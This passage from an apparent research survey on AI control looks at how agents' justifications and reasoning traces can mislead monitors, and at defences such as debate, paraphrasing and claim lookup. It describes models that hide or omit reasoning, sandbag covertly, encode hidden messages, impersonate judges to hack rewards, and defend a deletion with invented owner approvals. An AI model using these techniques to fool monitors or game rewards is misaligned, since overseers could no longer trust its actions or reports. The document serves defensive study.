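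OpenAI thinks this fits an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment. Part of the gap in the coding test came from where the monitor set its threshold. Motivated reasoning is worse for a monitor than an empty trace, because it gives the monitor a plausible rationale for passing the action, one the agent may itself believe. With an empty trace, the monitor has to judge the action alone.

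The better results from actions alone are partly real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged a hint more often. In one test, though, Astra scored better only because it hid leaked figures less well than Sol did, and it would be unwise to count on that lasting.

Astra also has much more control over its trace. OpenAI tested this by instructing models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. In traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra filled one trace with thoughts about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. UK AISI, in its own tests for the system card, measured compliance of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

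A reasoning trace that the agent can't control is a bit like a log of tool calls. It may be incomplete, but the agent didn't choose what went into it. Once the agent can choose, the trace becomes more like the cheap talk in the economists' models, though it keeps some value as long as the agent doesn't use its control. Monitors can't be sure of that from the trace alone, so they have to rely on tests of how the agent behaves when it knows someone is reading. In one such test, OpenAI found that Astra wrote much less reasoning as soon as it learned of the monitor, although nobody had told it to hide anything.

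Some kinds of control over a reasoning trace are more worrying than others. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) separated the ability to leave things out of a trace from the abilities to add things and to change the style. Across twelve models, the ability to leave things out was sometimes associated with lower monitorability, while the other two were mostly associated with higher monitorability. Models that were good at leaving things out also tended to be slightly worse at the other two. An overall compliance rate can therefore mislead, though not much in Astra's case, because its control increased for all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested.

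Van Deventer and colleagues also found that models' earlier low scores for controlling their reasoning were too reassuring. Qwen3-32B nearly always begins its reasoning with "Okay", and this opening seems to stop it from following instructions that it has otherwise processed. When the researchers blocked the usual openings, its compliance rose from about 8% to 25%. Some of its apparent inability to control its reasoning therefore came from a habit that a developer could remove unintentionally.

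The third change is that Astra can do more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI estimates that its time horizon on competition maths problems without written reasoning is about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. (The time horizon is roughly how long a person needs for the hardest problems that the model gets right half the time.) UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can carry out more kinds of misbehaviour without leaving any sign in the trace.

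Reading the agent's reasoning remains most useful against plans that take a lot of thought, which probably include some of the most dangerous ones. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult maths problems while doing other work, choosing problems that Astra can't solve without written reasoning. A full-view monitor looking for unrelated maths caught it every time.

OpenAI's tests of deliberate sabotage partly reverse the ranking from December 2025. When the agent was told to hide what it was doing, monitors that saw its actions did much better than monitors that saw only its reasoning, and a full-view monitor tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost nothing. In one case, however, a specialised full-view monitor passed a harmful change because Astra described it as a permitted test. The biggest weakness was sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch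 covert sandbagging reliably, and in this case seeing the actions can't make up for reasoning that reveals nothing.

Lower monitorability also makes some of Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, so some of the difference could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. Tests that measured actions directly are better evidence, and Astra improved on those too. On some extremely hard hacking problems, Sol at its highest reasoning effort attacked off-limits systems in 55% of runs, while Astra never did.

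OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that no significant part of training graded the traces directly, and quite confident that changes in architecture aren't responsible. Davies and Bearman mention press reports of a "looped" design that would let the model do more of its thinking internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed those reports. OpenAI found that control rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with its earlier models, and that the ability to work without written reasoning rose with it. If that holds up, a developer can follow the March 2025 advice and still lose much of the trace's value.

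### Reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as finding Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models". Google DeepMind also describes the model's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. The model has no more control over its reasoning trace than Gemini 3.1 Pro does at the same length. There is therefore less reason to suspect that Gemini has edited its trace, though the trace may still contain less that a monitor can use.

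Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning trace than Claude Mythos Preview, with the prompt that worked best. Anthropic's behavioural audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't match what the model does, but less of it in more powerful models. Low controllability doesn't protect against biased reasoning like that in the PyPI incident, because a model can produce such reasoning without editing its trace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

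Nobody can compare these reports to find out whose models are easiest to monitor. Davies and Bearman point out that the developers use different tasks, conditions and measures, and that outsiders can't repeat most of the tests without the raw traces. They want developers to break down the results for each monitor's view by type of threat, and to include a case in which the agent's reasoning is biased. Such a case would directly test for the failure in the PyPI incident, which an average over ordinary tasks could easily hide.

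Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Its system card raises a different difficulty, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and judged that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Developers measure monitorability in tests, so if a model reasons differently when it suspects it is being tested, the scores may not carry over to ordinary use.

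## One-sided advice and debate: experiments with human and model judges

In a consultancy experiment, a model's task is to argue for an answer, whereas most of the agents in OpenAI's monitorability tests had no reason to argue with their monitor. Researchers assign the model, called the consultant, one of two answers, and it tries to persuade a judge who knows less than it does. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions before choosing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge. A monitor reading an agent's case for an action is also in that position, which makes consultancy the closest laboratory counterpart to an agent justifying itself.

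In a debate, a second model argues for the other answer, and the judge reads both sides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

### The 2024 experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both designs with questions about science-fiction stories that the consultants and debaters could read but the judges couldn't. A tool marked quotations as verified if the words appeared in the story. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

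| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Since the consultant is right half the time, accuracy under consultancy depends only on how much more often the judge agrees with right consultants than with wrong ones:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (agreement when the consultant is right − agreement when it is wrong).

A judge that always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. By this formula, human judges were about 56 percentage points more likely to agree with a consultant who was right than with one who was wrong. For the model judges, the difference was only about 8 points.

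Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge found most persuasive. As the arguments became more persuasive, a model judge's accuracy fell under consultancy and rose under debate. The selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, perhaps because models trained to be honest already argue well for true answers. An agent that has learned which justifications its monitor accepts may resemble these more persuasive consultants.

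When human judges chose the wrong answer under consultancy, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for that answer. A debating opponent has every incentive to supply those quotations, so debate directly remedies the kind of omission Milgrom's salesman makes.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including some where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

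| Questions | Judge's accuracy with debate, compared with consultancy | Judge's accuracy with debate, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Higher | Higher, except for Gemma 7B |
| Text questions, nothing hidden | Higher | Higher for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 7B |
| Questions with images, nothing hidden | Higher | No clear difference |

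Debate therefore beats consultancy partly because consultancy hurts judges' performance. On the questions with images, judges did clearly worse after hearing a consultant than alone. A monitor that already has all the evidence may gain little from an opponent arguing against the agent, and it might do just as well by not reading the agent's case.

The same paper looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how an agent behaves. The consultant was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of question. The judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because most of the answers were right. As in the invented example of 1,000 actions, the miss rate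 can fall a lot with little or no gain in accuracy.

### Advice that moves people whether or not it is right

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about Covid-19, first alone and then with GPT-4o acting either as a consultant or as two debaters. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it slightly overall, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The figures below regroup the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right, and show a much larger effect.

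| Consultant | Sessions | Person agreed beforehand | Person agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 39% | 63% |

Agreement rose by 22 to 24 points in both cases. The consultant made people more likely to accept its answer, but no better at judging whether it was right. Of those who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, only 49% kept it.

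Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but stayed near chance with consultancy, moving from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some of the improvement under debate may be a return towards chance, since that group started below 50%. In both experiments, a lone adviser didn't help people on average, and adding an opponent probably did.

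People have better reason to defer to an agent that is usually right than to a consultant who is wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people to answer hard questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them, and told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online, and became more confident in those answers even when the model was wrong.

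Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both. A human reviewer is therefore most useful for things the human knows and the model doesn't.

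### What an opponent has to contribute

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a judge even though nothing is hidden from it. A model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then defended it. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was right.

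The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. In the three pairings that improved, judges passed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones at about the same rate as without the critic. The critic therefore made these judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas the defences in *Gaming the Judge* mostly made judges stricter.

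The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its objections. In one of the failed pairings, adding a critic seemed to make the judge, gpt-oss-20B, check less. Without the critic, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With the critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarised what it had been told. Since the evidence comes from only five pairings, these two conditions for when a critic helps are still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

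On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit came from opposition and not just from more text. After the first critique, further rounds of argument added almost nothing. This suggests that a monitor could be made harder to sway with fairly little extra compute, by asking another model once for the best objection to the agent's action and then checking that objection.

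Suppose the agent argues that `orders_eu` is an unused staging copy. A critic could reply that the database has two hundred live connections, and the monitor could confirm this with one query. But if the agent claims that the owner approved the deletion by phone, the critic can only point out that there is no proof, which gives the monitor no new information.

Even a correct objection doesn't always help the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

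Elasky's conditions also create a problem for AI control, because a critic that outperforms the monitor is probably a stronger model, and operators may have less reason to trust it. The monitor can reduce this risk by acting only on objections it has confirmed. A dishonest critic could still fail to report a real danger, but it couldn't get a harmless action blocked by inventing one.

### Arguments that an opponent cannot refute

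Some false arguments take much longer to refute than to make. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. An agent could similarly defend a deletion by citing forty configuration files that each take several steps to check.

An obfuscated argument is harder still to answer. The adviser splits its case into many steps so that neither side can feasibly find the one that is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example in which finding the flaw would require factoring a large number. Both sides know that a flaw exists, but an opponent who has to name the false step out of 100 has a 1% chance of guessing right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that in earlier versions of debate, a dishonest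 debater could use such an argument to force a draw.

The proposed remedy is to have the opponent assign a probability to each step instead of pointing to the false one. In the example, it could honestly report that one of the hundred steps is probably false by giving each a 1% chance of being wrong. So far, the support for this remedy is only theoretical. A monitor doesn't have to settle the argument, so it can more simply refuse any irreversible action whose justification is too long to check, though this would cause some false alarms.

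Style can also influence people when an opponent is present. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. Taken together, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one style.

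The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one model judge, so 8.6 points is probably higher than the effect of such a style in general. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the trick. The experiment shows that having an opponent doesn't by itself cancel the effect of style, but one who could respond to the style might reduce its effect.

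Debate has helped model judges less consistently than it has helped people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, which could be chance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy. These judges already knew most of the answers, so persuasion could change more right verdicts than wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues got better results with model judges that were given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people, which reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate. An operator who plans to add a critic should therefore test it with the actual monitor.

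### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In the experiments so far, researchers told a model to argue for an answer. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours outputs like those rated highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, training can reward a model for making its answers look right.

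Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how often human evaluators missed errors in model outputs from before and after RLHF. They used two small models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the training reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
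|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but human evaluators approved their outputs more often. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes for answers both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs written after it.

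On the questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. This is close to in-band persuasion. The programs misled people by being harder to read while still passing the few tests evaluators wrote, which is closer to disguise. The reward for programs was a stand-in for human approval, chosen because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

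A detector based on a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models. A model that has only learned what people approve of may have no internal sign of deceit to detect.

In the most informative follow-up, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while its rewards kept rising. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

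The researchers then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the known answers. Accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

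The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although Elasky and colleagues had found that replies did not help with critics that had not been trained to win. Telling the critic to be an honest broker did not change what it learned, because it was rewarded for winning.

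Impersonating a judge is easy to notice, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that training can also easily produce ordinary wrong solutions that model judges of maths answers accept. Developers who use a monitor's verdicts as a reward may therefore produce an agent whose justifications sway that monitor and look unremarkable to everyone else.

### People at the approval prompt

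The human judges in these experiments were trying to reach a verdict, but someone who approves an agent's commands all day may barely read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

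The published totals are enough to fill in all four combinations.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone, so having a person click through every prompt adds almost no protection. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

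This experiment measures inattention to approval prompts, not susceptibility to persuasion. Anthropic didn't vary what the agent said in favour of the command, and a tester who doesn't read the prompt can't be persuaded by it. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them more careless than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in an announcement that the product would become the default. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the commands in this test, so the 89% doesn't show how much harmless work the reviewer would have interrupted.

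Even so, the gap is very large, and Anthropic's usage data show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most commands are presumably harmless and people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, they suggest that people engage more when they are asked less often and about something more substantial.

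### Sending a disputed case to a person

When a monitor flags an action and the agent defends it, the system can ask a human. The approval study suggests doing this rarely, because people who see dozens of prompts stop reading them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which may be few enough for someone to examine properly. Three minutes is probably too little time to judge a long or technical case, judging by the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

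A person who sees only the action and the agent's explanation is in a consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people in that position moved towards wrong advice as readily as towards right advice. The request should therefore also include the monitor's objection and the evidence behind it, ideally before the agent's case. The request should be short, since the person may otherwise lose patience before reaching the part that matters.

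For a high-stakes decision, an operator could ask several people. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into group votes and found that debate raised the accuracy of a simple majority from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the question after a debate didn't improve people's accuracy further. Collecting separate verdicts is therefore at least as accurate as holding a meeting, and it takes less time.

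Who is asked may matter more than any of this. A general reviewer asked whether deleting `orders_eu` is safe has to weigh the agent's argument against the monitor's, but the database's owner can say whether they approved it without hearing either argument.

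## Paraphrasing the justification or checking its claims

The owner of `orders_eu` could settle the matter with one message, but owners are sometimes unavailable, and few would tolerate a question about every deletion. When the monitor can't ask the owner, it has to evaluate the agent's justification. Another model could reword the justification before the monitor reads it, or the monitor could check its claims. Rewording is easier to add, but researchers developed it for other problems, and it probably does little against the justifications that mislead monitors most.

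### Where paraphrasing comes from

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning affects its answers. A model might store information in its choice between two synonyms and use it later. The researchers had a second model reword the first part of a model's reasoning, then let the original model continue from the reworded version to an answer. The second model never saw the question, so it was unlikely to steer the reasoning towards the right answer. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all of the eight sets of questions, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry important information.

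Two months later, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used paraphrasing against adversarial strings, which look like gibberish. An attacker finds these strings by automated search and adds them to a harmful request to make a model comply. ChatGPT reworded each request before the target model received it. The table shows how often three small models complied.

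| Target model | Request alone | With the string | With the string, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Rewording removed the string's effect but kept the request. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the string, so the defence barely helped.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, wanted to destroy hidden codes, and first showed that such a code can work. They trained GPT-3.5 to agree with users' politics. The model could infer those politics only by working out which election a user's biography referred to. It began its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election, instead of naming the election. Its answers matched the user's politics 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered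 directly.

Roger and Greenblatt then hid random messages in models' answers, had GPT-3.5 reword the answers, and tried to recover the messages. They estimated that rewording, combined with a penalty for odd-looking answers, would let through at most about 3 bits per kilobyte on average, enough to pick out one of eight messages in roughly 170 words. The rewriter has to be too weak to read or reproduce the encoding, so a weaker trusted model is well suited to the job.

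### What survives rewording

A monitoring system could use the same method by having a trusted model reword the agent's reasoning, messages and labels, then giving the monitor the new text with the original command. This removes the agent's phrasing and tone, including any trigger phrase that affects the monitor. But if the agent describes something as "a staging copy the owner has approved" and nobody approved it, the reworded text still contains the false claim.

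In one example from *Gaming the Judge*, a web agent was about to search a shop for men's black dress shoes. One rewrite of its justification, meant to make the agent sound competent, called the search a "confident and decisive step". A neutral paraphrase would probably tone that down. Another rewrite invented progress, claiming that the search was already bringing up the right kind of shoes. A paraphraser that sees only this text can't detect that the claim is false, so it has no basis for removing it.

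Slanted interpretation also survives paraphrasing. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes a model trained to hide an applicant's nationality in a summary of a loan application. The same model then had to accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. In this artificial task, the right decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The model was correct every time with the original summaries. The table shows how often it was correct after a mild or an aggressive rewrite of the summaries. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

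| How the summary showed nationality | Mild rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the most relevant to justifications. The summary might present an applicant's education as a sign of earning potential or as overqualification, and neither rewrite removed the slant. An agent can slant a justification in the same way, calling a deletion "routine cleanup of an idle copy" without inventing any event. But the researchers had trained the reader to use these signals, so although the slant survives rewriting, the result doesn't show that it would sway an ordinary monitor.

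### Whether rewording makes judges harder to sway

Paraphrasing should therefore reduce the influence of style more than the influence of invented facts. This is an inference, because there appears to be no published experiment measuring how paraphrasing persuasive justifications changes a judge's or monitor's miss rate. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) covers eight defences for model judges, including splitting words into smaller pieces and putting delimiters around the text, but not paraphrasing. If the inference is right, paraphrasing mostly addresses the smaller effect in the web-agent experiments, where invented progress misled judges much more than confident style did.

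The closest quantitative tests measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that rewriting answers in another style, with little change to their content, lowered a measure of this bias by about 61% for Llama 3.1 8B (from 18.7% to 7.2%) and 30% for Qwen2.5-7B (from 8.4% to 5.9%). The content may account for the remaining bias.

Heavier paraphrasing can bring back a bias that lighter paraphrasing reduces. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) examines cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong and a competitor's was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms led judges to choose the right answer more often. But when the judge reworded the competitor's answer so that both sounded like its own, the bias toward its own answer returned. Mahbub and Feng think that when the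 styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. By analogy, a monitor that reads only neutral prose may rely more on whether a claim seems plausible, as "this is a staging copy" does.

Rewording could even help a dishonest agent. In a 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues, the judges mostly marked answers down for emotional language. Paraphrasing a desperate plea as a calm request would therefore remove language that counted against the agent.

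A simple program can do some kinds of clean-up, such as making formatting uniform, without changing the claims or needing a second model to reword anything. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that people preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time, while four of five model judges preferred them 73% to 97% of the time. It recommends making the formatting uniform before judging, or telling the judge to ignore it.

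### Neutral summaries and lists of claims

A stronger rewrite can discard whatever doesn't bear on the decision. Roger and Greenblatt tried a version in which the rewriter was also given the question and kept only the information relevant to it. On maths problems, GPT-3.5's rewrites of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage in quality. For the deletion of `orders_eu`, a neutral summary could leave out how carefully the agent had worked and how urgent the job was. But the rewriter would then decide what is relevant, which is part of the monitor's job.

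Another option is to extract a list of claims and drop the argument that connects them:

- The agent claims that `orders_eu` is a staging copy.
- The agent claims that its owner approved the deletion.

The list leaves out the conclusion that the deletion is safe. It also reduces three mentions of the approval to one, so the monitor can't count the repeats as extra evidence. The words "the agent claims" may also help, because Brown and colleagues' judges gave less weight to notes that were hedged or seemed to come from the agent.

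The extractor has to look beyond plain assertions, because script names and instructions to sub-agents can imply the same claims without stating them.

All of these rewrites can lose evidence. In the loan experiment, another model compared the rewrites with the originals and found that the mild rewriter preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. The aggressive rewriter turned "$11,457" into "more than $11,000", and in one case changed annual expenses into monthly ones without changing the figure. The researchers then tested the aggressive rewriter on 2,000 ordinary summaries with no hidden signal, using a model that had never learned the codes to judge the applications. The share of bad applications accepted, which corresponds to a monitor's miss rate, rose from 33% to 41% because vaguer language had removed some of the warning signs, such as high expenses. The share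 of good applications rejected fell from 29% to 26%.

A paraphrase would harm a monitor most by dropping a line like "can't find any approval, but the name looks like staging". A summary might reduce it to "the agent believes this is a staging copy", which removes the best reason to stop the deletion. Paraphrasing could also alter identifiers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests that a strong paraphraser could replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a different random one. This would destroy a code hidden in the number, but a similar rule might change "ticket 4417" to a ticket that doesn't exist or one that records somebody else's approval.

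An operator can limit these losses by keeping the original text and running a separate check on it for admissions. That check could raise an alarm but never cancel one, as in the stricter rule for code comments. The rewriter should also copy names, numbers and expressions of doubt exactly.

Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added only 5% to the price but 50% to the waiting time. Paraphrasing can also moderately reduce a model's performance when the model continues from the paraphrased text. A monitoring system can avoid that loss by giving the paraphrase only to the monitor.

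The rewriter can also be persuaded or manipulated. If persuaded, it may write "the owner approved the deletion" as a fact, and the monitor will then receive the agent's claim as a statement from a trusted model. Jain and colleagues showed that someone with full access to a rewriting model can find a prompt that makes it return an adversarial string word for word. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes a defence in which the same model rewords the incoming text and then does the task, so the same attack may fool it at both steps. Roger and Greenblatt left out attacks aimed at the rewriter, so their low figure for the information that survives paraphrasing doesn't cover this risk.

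### Looking the claims up

A monitor with a list of claims can also check them. It can work out where the evidence for each claim should be, look there without the agent's help, and reach a verdict from what it finds. Suppose the agent now gives a fuller justification for deleting `orders_eu`.

| Claim | Where the monitor could look | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It is a staging copy | Server settings and live connections | Whether it holds the only copy of something |
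| Dana Ruiz owns it and approved the deletion | Permissions list and ticket 4417 | Whether she knew what it contained |
| Nothing has used it for 60 days | Connection log | Whether a quarterly job needs it |
| The application works without it | A test run on an isolated copy | Anything the tests don't cover |
| The agent only wants to free up space | Nowhere | The whole claim |

Ticket 4417 might exist but approve deleting old backups, not this database, or the agent might have written the approval itself. So the monitor needs to check who wrote the approval, when, and for what action, using records the agent can't edit. Free text in a ticket could also contain a prompt injection, so a safer lookup would return only fixed fields, such as the approver's identity and the name of the database.

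A monitor with little time should start with the claims that could change its verdict. If it would block the deletion unless the owner had approved it, it should check for that approval first. If it finds no approval, it doesn't need to run any tests.

The example of 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, shows how much looking up the owner's approval could help the monitor. Suppose every agent claims that the owner approved, so the claim alone carries no information, and the monitor finds a matching approval for 80% of the benign actions and 2% of the harmful ones. A match has a likelihood ratio (harmful to benign) of 2/80, which lowers the probability of harm from 1% to about 0.03%. A missing match has a ratio of 98/20, which raises the probability to 4.7%.

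At the same 0.5% threshold, the monitor passes the actions that have a match and blocks the rest. It lets through 2 harmful actions and blocks 1,980 benign ones, for a total loss of 2 × 199 + 1,980 = 2,378. A monitor that can't look anything up blocks everything, for a loss of 9,900. These rates are invented, but real ones would depend on how the organisation records approvals, not on how well the agent writes. To change them, an agent would have to forge an approval or talk a person into giving one.

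The monitor should ignore any claim it can't verify. But if what the agent claims would have left a record and the monitor finds none, that absence counts against the action, as in the example. It's also best to leave unverified claims out of the text the monitor reads for its final verdict, because the confirmed claims may make them seem more credible, as Mahmud and colleagues warn.

### Evidence from judges and reviewers that check

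*Gaming the Judge* ends by calling for judges that verify an agent's reasoning against observable evidence. Liu and Gao's results are encouraging, since checking each false assurance against the code helped their model more than reading the code first did. But Brown and colleagues' Claude judges often found the right evidence and still deferred to a false expert. A system could prevent this by applying a fixed rule after the lookup, such as blocking any deletion that depends on a claim the log contradicts. This suggestion is based on their result, but they did not test it.

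OpenAI's code reviewer is the largest example of a reviewer that checks for itself. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. This is the pattern one would expect if the reviewer had become more discerning and not just stricter.

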